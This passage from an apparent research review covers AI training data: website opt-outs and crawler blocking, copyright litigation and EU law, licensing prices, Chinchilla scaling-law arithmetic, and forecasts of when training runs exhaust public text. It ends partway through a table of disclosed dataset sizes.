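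The original robots.txt format also lets owners specify which crawlers may visit a site, but not how they may use its text. An owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know which crawlers collect pages for search and which for training. Some companies have added special names for this purpose, such as Google-Extended, which owners can block to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced a more direct method, which lets owners tell all crawlers that their text may not be used for AI training by including "ai-train=no" in a line of robots.txt.

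An opt-out does little about text already collected. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site but keeps the pages it gathered before the rules changed, as Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* If a newspaper blocked crawlers in 2024, its older articles stayed in the archive and only its later ones were protected.

### Blocks, logins and payment

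Companies such as Cloudflare run servers between a website and its visitors, so they can refuse a crawler's request. Cloudflare carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) describes a narrower change, in which Cloudflare has since then asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block these crawlers.

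Website owners have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers, because AI companies send them few visitors relative to the pages they fetch. In mid-2025, by Cloudflare's count, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages per visitor, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

Network blocks are hard to count because they leave no trace in a public file. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups and encountered "soft blocks" on 7% to 15% of them, mostly because the site had detected a bot. The test used researchers' browsers rather than AI crawlers, so it shows that such blocking is common but not how much training text it protects.

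With a login wall or paywall, the server sends the full text only to people with an account, and a crawler without one gets a sign-in form or the first few lines. Under a newer arrangement, pay per crawl, the server returns the web's standard code for "payment required" (402) and a price, which the crawler's operator can accept or decline. One such system was still in closed testing in September 2026, according to *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026).

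### How much text carries a restriction

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of website restrictions on AI training data. It comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, and covers about 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Almost 4,000 of the domains were chosen because they supplied the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three datasets. The researchers used Internet Archive copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024.

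The study counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked at least one AI developer or web archive. About 1% of tokens in the three datasets were restricted in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% were by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in the year to April 2024. News sites drove much of this rise, with nearly 45% of their tokens restricted, up from 3% in 2023.

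The "at least one" rule makes these figures too high for any single developer. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens excluded OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Many site owners had probably never heard of Meta's crawler.

Terms of service are far more restrictive than robots.txt files. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms limited crawling or the use of their data. But most crawlers don't read these terms, which often contradict the site's robots.txt file.

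Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025, bringing the total to between 7% and 11%. The forecast seems to have been about right. When Fan and colleagues applied the rules in force in January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a filtered dataset of educational web pages, they had to remove 8% of its tokens.

| Researchers | Date | What they measured | Share restricted |
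|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in three datasets | 5% to 7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from the largest sources | 20% to 33% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August to September 2025 | Top million websites, GPTBot only | 10.6% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | 1.3% |

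The last two rows count websites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers popular sites, 9.5% of which also block Common Crawl's crawler. Lawenda checked nearly every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German site that Common Crawl had recently recorded, most of them obscure. Sites on a list of the world's most popular opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, depending on the country. So the low average is compatible with heavy restrictions on the sites that supply the most text.

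Lawenda's figure is also probably too low, because a Common Crawl list leaves out sites that exclude its crawler. In a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list.

Many website owners who opt out of AI training may not know they have. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, appears to have added an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. This default setting accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

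Restrictions can also lower the average quality of the data that remains available. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. According to Lawenda's summary of the study, 60% of the reputable sites that had a robots.txt file excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites.

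### Fair use in American courts

American copyright law allows people to copy a work without permission if the use is "fair". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. The defendant has a stronger case if the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

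In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on books was fair use. He compared the training to how people read books, remember their themes and style, and later write something new, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026).

Alsup judged separately how Anthropic had acquired the books. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and Alsup held that this was fair use too. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection, including some it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that keeping this collection was not fair use, because storing books for future use does not transform them and the pirated copies replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. He did not decide whether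 a company may download a pirated book solely to train on it.

Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The fund covers about 482,000 listed works at roughly $3,000 each before fees, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The settlement pays for piracy and does not include a licence to train. It also does not release Anthropic from claims over Claude's output or over unlisted books. Newer lawsuits also focus on how companies acquire and store data. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) reports that the owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs are seeking $48.6 million from Anthropic, or about $177,000 a song.

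Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, decided a similar case in Meta's favour but warned that training would "in many circumstances" not be fair use. He was concerned that models could flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Music publishers now make this argument against Anthropic, citing nearly 120,000 requests over six months for Claude to write lyrics. Anthropic replies that the publishers cannot name a specific instance of harm. Judge Eumi Lee heard both sides on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. The main question is whether competition from a new song counts as harm under copyright law even if the song copies nobody's words.

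The first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, decided by the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026, ROSS had trained a legal search engine on questions that contractors wrote using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The judges held that ROSS had copied the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw, although it could have worked from the court opinions, which are free to copy. They distinguished ROSS's system from generative AI because ROSS's system could not write anything original.

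One part of the judges' reasoning could still hurt companies that train language models. They counted damage to the market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. If other courts follow them, every licence an AI company buys helps prove that a market exists and that unlicensed copying harms it. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* points out that this is circular, because if training is fair use, nobody needs a licence and there is no market to harm. The article treats the question as open for highly transformative uses.

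The New York Times case could settle more of this. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its suit is now one of about a dozen grouped before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. News publishers say the companies copied 10.8 million of their works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November.

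The US Justice Department supports OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case, arguing that the public benefits of training far outweigh any harm to competitors (filing quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026)). The best evidence for the Times comes from the defendants' emails. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period", according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*.

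That email is more relevant to answering questions about the news than to training. In its own brief, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. If a court agreed, the supply of training data would stay mostly intact, but AI companies would have to pay for fresh news.

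### The opt-out in European law

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rightholder has reserved the right to this use. Lawful access includes access to pages that are freely available online, and reservations for online content must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. A line in robots.txt can therefore have legal force in the EU even though no technology enforces it.

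The EU's highest court has yet to decide whether this exception covers language models. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian publisher brought over answers from Gemini. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, said that the exception generally allows training if rightholders have not opted out. But he advised the court not to rule on that point, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Society for Computers & Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*). The court usually follows its advisers and will rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot*).

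How much text the European opt-out removes depends on what counts as a reservation. In its statement *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council reads Szpunar's reasoning as support for reservations in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a site's terms. Lawenda's survey suggests that accepting such reservations would change little, since sites that opt out only in their terms would add about 5% to the number of German opt-outs.

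But Lawenda looked only for terms that mention text mining or AI training. Longpre and colleagues also counted general bans on crawling, and found that nearly half of all tokens came from sites with restrictive terms. If judges accepted those general bans too, the opt-out could cover several times as much text as robots.txt does. It is also unsettled whether a default such as Shoptet's counts as the rightholder's decision.

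### What licences cost

David Buttle, who founded a publishers' licensing coalition, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed licensing deals with publishers. Few of the prices are public. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the *Journal*'s owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These sums are small for a leading AI company, though large for a publisher.

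Sellers have begun to price training separately from retrieval, in which a model looks up a text to answer a question. Lorica describes an academic publisher that offers selected books to AI research products for retrieval but does not allow training on them.

The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of how much the law can change the price of books. At 100,000 words, a book holds about 125,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take eight million books:

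8 million books × $3,000 (the settlement payment) = $24 billion

8 million books × $20 (an assumed shop price) = $160 million

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy one copy of each book and scan it. If higher courts decided that training needs the author's permission, the cost could rise towards $3,000 per book, about 150 times the cost of buying copies. Authors might accept less for a licence, since the $3,000 settled a piracy claim.

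### Messages and private platforms

Most of the text people write online is in private messages, which AI companies cannot easily buy. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and even Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cannot. An email provider may be technically able to read its users' mail, but training on it would risk breaking privacy law and losing customers. It could also expose what users wrote, because models can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them.

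Companies set different limits on training with the data they hold. Nature's *The AI revolution is running out of data* (Jones, 2024) reported that Meta trains on sounds and images from its virtual-reality headsets. The video-calling service Zoom promises not to train on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trains on its customers' recordings after removing identifying details. The legality of scraping other companies' private content was untested at the time.

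These limits favour companies with large platforms. Meta can train on material that users have posted to its services, while a competitor would need Meta's consent.

### Less text, or more expensive text

Longpre and colleagues argue that restrictions, if developers respect them, will quickly reduce the amount, variety and freshness of training data. The alternative view is that the text remains available to anyone who pays, so restrictions mainly limit it to developers who can afford it. Both views predict more blocking, but they differ on whether the blocked text matters for training and whether developers can buy access to it.

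Fan and colleagues tested the first point. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on the same dataset without sites that had opted out by January 2025. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

The filtered model's small lead comes from a single test, and without it the model trained on everything would be ahead by about 0.3 points. One reason the difference is tiny either way is that other sites republish blocked text. The filtered dataset still had about three quarters as many documents with passages matching the *New York Times* as the unfiltered one.

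The filtered model did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at spotting deliberately altered claims. In another experiment, adding text from blocked medical sites late in training noticeably improved medical knowledge. Text that owners restrict therefore seems replaceable for general purposes but harder to replace in specialist fields.

All three models in this experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so it compared different mixtures of text and can't show what happens when text is scarce. The shares in the audits are more useful for estimating how much text restrictions remove. If they apply to the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, obeying robots.txt removes about 8 trillion. Obeying every restrictive term of service as well might bring the loss to half, which would still leave over three times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. So far, restrictions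 on public text have not come close to exhausting the supply, though losing half would matter to a developer who wanted to use all of it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some news sites block the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner has a licence. These publishers seem to use blocking as a way to bargain. *terms.txt* reports that GPTBot is the crawler site owners most often block by name and also the one they most often allow by name. University researchers cannot afford such licences, and Longpre told Nature that academics would be hit hardest. Academics also depend on Common Crawl, which many sites block to stop AI companies from using its archive.

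The price view works less well where developers have nobody to bargain with. A developer can negotiate with News Corp, but not with thousands of small shops that opted out through a default setting, unless a platform or network company sells access on their behalf. Pay per crawl could solve this if owners and AI companies adopt it widely.

The evidence suggests that restrictions mainly raise the price of public text for large companies, but reduce the supply of data for academics, for some specialist subjects and for private messages. Over time, unpaid use could also reduce how much people write, because publishers may close if chatbots draw away enough of their readers. Microsoft found that readers clicked through to the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine.

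## What a model gains from more data

Large developers can still obtain a great deal of public text despite the restrictions on it. Premise 4 is that training on more of this text makes models far more capable. Researchers can predict fairly well how extra text changes a model's errors, but much less well how it changes what the model can do.

### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict the error of a larger one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that error falls smoothly as models, datasets and computation grow. When data was the only limit, doubling it lowered the error by about 6%. They advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer would train a model with about 5.5 times as many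 parameters on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rest are constants:

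- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and α give the error that comes from having too few parameters. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for the error that comes from too little training text. B/D^β is called the data term.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that the formula assumes the model reads each token only once.

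Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times as many of each. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the error. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, so when they measured a model partway through, its learning rate had not yet been fully lowered. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

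The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from finding the best split of a fixed amount of computation. At the best split, 1% more tokens would lower the error by as much as 1% more parameters:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Since α and β are similar, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes little with scale. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gives an optimum of 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion.

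DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as a better method of adjusting the parameters, but the smaller model clearly benefited from training on more data.

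### The refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the formula by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these runs poorly for two reasons. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as the original researchers confirmed.

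| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both Chinchilla's design and the other methods in the same paper. The refit constants imply about 20, which supports the rule. The refit also showed that the rule is uncertain for large models, since the data are consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

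### From 15 to 30 trillion tokens

The exponent β determines how much of the data term disappears when a developer adds text. With the original value:

2^−0.2849 ≈ 0.82, so doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term

10^−0.2849 ≈ 0.52, so ten times the data removes about 48%

With the refitted β, the figures are 22% and 57%. But the data term is only a small part of the error once a model has read trillions of tokens:

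| Training tokens | Data term, original constants | Data term, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 30 trillion | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| 60 trillion | 0.049 | 0.019 |
| 150 trillion | 0.038 | 0.014 |

With the original constants, increasing the training data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens for a model with Llama 3's 70 billion parameters lowers the total error by 0.7%, from 1.851 to 1.838. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.7% to 15.9%. With the refit, the error falls by only 0.4%.

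Returns diminish because each doubling of the text removes a fifth of the remaining error due to limited data, and needs twice as much new text as the doubling before it. They never stop completely, because four fifths of that error is always left. But even unlimited text would lower this model's total error by only about 4% with the original constants and 2% with the refit, because the rest comes from the model's size and the unpredictability of text.

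All of this assumes that the developer pays for twice as much computation. If computation is fixed, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens can have only 35 billion parameters, and both sets of constants predict that it would be slightly worse. Llama 3 already had about 214 tokens per parameter, over ten times the Chinchilla ratio of 20, which minimises error for a given training budget but doesn't include the cost of serving users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain models like this on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

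The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, since the original runs stopped at 500 billion tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. Equally good fits to the same set gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given error that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts less accurately the further researchers extrapolate it.

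### From prediction error to ability

A small fall in error can still matter a lot. With the original constants, the predicted error is 1.967 for Gopher and 1.921 for Chinchilla, a difference of 2.4%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would lower the error by a little over a quarter of that difference, with either set of constants. One likely reason small differences matter is that the error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens depend on spelling, grammar and common phrases. A model could get much better at the few tokens that depend on a fact or a calculation without changing the average much.

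Test scores don't rise in step with falling error, so we can't conclude that doubling Llama 3's data would add a quarter of 7.6 points. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites evidence that scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the same fall in error can produce a large gain in the middle of the curve and almost none at either end. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that test performance followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists several other patterns, including tests on which models show no ability until they reach a certain scale and tests on which larger models do worse.

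The relationship also depends on the model's training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared over 6,000 saved versions of models from different stages of training. Models trained on the same dataset that had the same error on ordinary text predicted the correct answers to test questions about equally well, even when they differed in size or basic design. Changing the dataset shifted the relationship substantially.

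These results are about the probability a model gives to the right answer, which can improve while its score stays the same. On one set of hard science questions, a model called Mamba gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers but never scored above chance.

A low error on random web pages may also reflect knowledge that few people want. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on web pages, with Alibaba's newer Qwen3, whose training included a lot of synthetic mathematics and code. The essay suggests that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Qwen3 is far better at the things people test. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this difference, because D counts a token of spam the same as a token of a textbook.

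### Better recipes or better datasets

The most direct comparison of data with other improvements is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. The researchers took one public dataset and one public model recipe (the model's design and training method) for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice.

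At the largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, models trained on the 2025 dataset needed a twelfth of the computation to match the scores of models trained on the 2019 dataset. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. These reductions averaged a factor of 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 for recipes.

The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent savings would multiply to about 44-fold, and changing both together saved only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the savings overlap a good deal, at least in computation. On these tests, changing the dataset alone produced most of the improvement.

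The gain came mainly from better text rather than more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 dataset already had about 9 billion. The later datasets were far larger, but training models this small required little of the extra text. Most of the datasets are also selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so people mainly improved how they extracted and chose the text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

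The study's main weakness is its small scale. Llama 3's training took about 630,000 times as much computation as the study's largest runs. The researchers point out that small models have little room for useless text, so careful selection may help them more than it helps large ones. Some recipe improvements also only help at larger scales, where they prevent training from breaking down, and the study would miss most of that benefit.

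The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A test of programming or law might have ranked the datasets differently. The factor of 12 is good evidence that the choice of text can matter enormously for small models, but it is not a reliable estimate for the largest ones.

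### When filtering stops helping

Filtering data for quality can save a lot of training. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of educational pages, matched one trained on 300 billion tokens of a baseline dataset. But filtering also shrinks the supply of text, so a developer with enough computation to train on the filtered text many times may find the discarded text worth using too.

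Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, and trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when training used little computation, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would ever do as well on unfiltered text as on filtered text.

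Larger models could even learn from damaged text. The researchers scrambled the word order of web pages and added up to eight times as much of this text as there was in the original sample. After long training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. A scrambled page still shows which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers expect false statements to do more harm, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that error.

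This result doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because the computation needed before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text rises steeply with the size of the collection. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that it takes about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times what one forecast expects for 2030. That estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They also tested only one filter, and better filters might stay useful for longer.

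*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied how much text a quality filter kept, across several model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear trend in the best amount to keep as computation grew. That study measured test scores, while Mohri and colleagues mainly measured prediction error, so both findings could be right. How strictly to filter a frontier model's data remains an open question.

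### Text as a complement to computation

Premise 4 is false if it means that more ordinary web text alone will make models far more capable. Doubling the training text for a model of Llama 3's size lowers its error by less than 1%, and doubling it without extra computation makes the model slightly worse. The case is stronger for better-chosen text, although the largest measured gains come from small models.

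More text is much more valuable to a developer who also has more computation. Suppose that somebody had 100 times the computation used for Chinchilla. The refitted formula predicts how much of the reducible error, meaning everything except E, would disappear with different ways of spending it:

| Use of the extra computation | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model only | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 42% |
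| Larger model and more text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 56% |
| More text only | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 39% |

Splitting resources between a larger model and more text works better than putting everything into either one, and it needs only a tenth as many tokens as putting everything into text. A developer who couldn't get any new text would still achieve three quarters of the best possible improvement. A shortage of text would therefore slow this kind of progress but not stop it, even without the gains from post-training, which the formula leaves out.

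## When training runs would use up public text

Developers get the most out of additional computation by also training on more text, so demand for text should rise with training budgets. Villalobos and colleagues compared that demand with the effective stock of public text, which they estimated at about 300 trillion tokens after filtering and allowing for repeated training on the same text. They forecast that a single training run would need the whole stock in about 2028. Since early 2025, however, the datasets that developers disclose have grown much more slowly than the forecast assumed, and a shortage of text is only one possible reason.

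### Projecting the demand for text

Villalobos and colleagues first fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time, using about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9-fold to 3-fold. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so at that rate they would pass a quadrillion (10^15) in 2029.

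Datasets can't grow like that for long unless computation grows too, so the paper also projects demand from computation. It combines the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule N equals D/20, which gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 6D²/20

D = √(20C/6)

The text a developer needs therefore grows with the square root of computation, and a hundredfold larger budget calls for ten times as much text. For datasets to keep growing 2.4-fold a year, computation has to grow almost sixfold a year. A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need

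D = √(20 × 5 × 10^28 ÷ 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10^14, or about 410 trillion tokens

The effective stock should be close to this size by then. At 5% a year, the middle of the paper's range for growth, it would grow from 300 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 365 trillion in 2028.

The researchers took future values of C from an earlier projection of the largest training runs. In its most extreme scenarios, developers spend 1% of the world's economic output on computation. The resulting computation-based projection closely matches the historical trend until about 2030 and then falls below it. The final forecast gives the two equal weight.

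### The forecast dates

Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. The date depends little on the size of the stock because demand grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, demand grows tenfold in about 2.6 years, so even if the stock were ten times larger than estimated, the date would move by less than three years. They estimate that adding all the text on private platforms and in messaging apps would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. The size of the stock would matter much more if growth in demand slowed.

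Overtraining brings the date forward. A developer who overtrains fivefold uses 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so the same computation requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Training datasets have historically grown that much in 11 months, so the forecast moves to 2027, with a training run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The researchers also built a simple model of developers' revenues and costs, in which overtraining by as much as 100-fold could maximise profit. A developer who overtrained the largest models that much would have used up the stock by 2025. Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3 model almost 100-fold, but developers usually overtrain their largest models less because of the cost.

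After using up the stock, developers could still make progress for a time by training larger models on the same text. In a toy calculation with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could improve models as much as increasing computation a hundredfold and enlarging the dataset to match. After that the gains level off.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much size alone can improve a model's performance. DeepSeek trained both versions of its V4 model on more than 32 trillion tokens. Before post-training, the smaller version, with 284 billion parameters, correctly answered 30% of the questions on a test of factual recall, while the larger one, with 1.6 trillion, answered 55%. Villalobos and colleagues also expected developers to find other sources of data or ways to learn more from the same text, so they did not forecast that AI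 progress would end in 2028.

### What happened to the 2022 forecast

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that training runs would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated that stock at about 10 trillion tokens, and training runs had passed that size by then. The software company Databricks trained a model called DBRX on 12 trillion tokens in March 2024, and Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion, a month later.

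The forecast of demand was therefore about right, but no shortage followed. The researchers had underestimated how much filtered web text and training on the same text more than once could add to the supply. A correction in 2024 made the projected date four years later. The current stock estimate could be too low for similar reasons.

### Dataset sizes since 2024

Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the historical trend implies

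15 trillion × 2.4 = 36 trillion tokens by April 2025

15 trillion × 2.4² ≈ 86 trillion tokens by April 2026

Even at 1.9-fold a year, the low end of the interval, a leading dataset would have held over 50 trillion tokens by April 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models, so outsiders cannot check the trend against those models. Villalobos and colleagues therefore left GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their data. They inferred that each was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, based on estimates of the computation used.

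Developers who let others download their models are more open about how much training data they use. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, found that the documentation for 37 of 41 such releases stated the size of the training data. The table's sources include *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI; *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), from Microsoft AI; *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), on a model from an American start-up; *LongCat-2.0*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan; and the most recent, *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi. The table also includes Inkling, the first model that the American start-up Thinking Machines released for download, with the token count that Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling*.

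| Model | Released | Trillions of tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40, including images | 36 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 45 |
| Arcee's Trinity Large | early 2026 | 17 | about 70 |
| Zhipu AI's GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 75 |
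| DeepSeek's V4 | April 2026 | over 32 | 86 |
| Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 33.6 | 100 |
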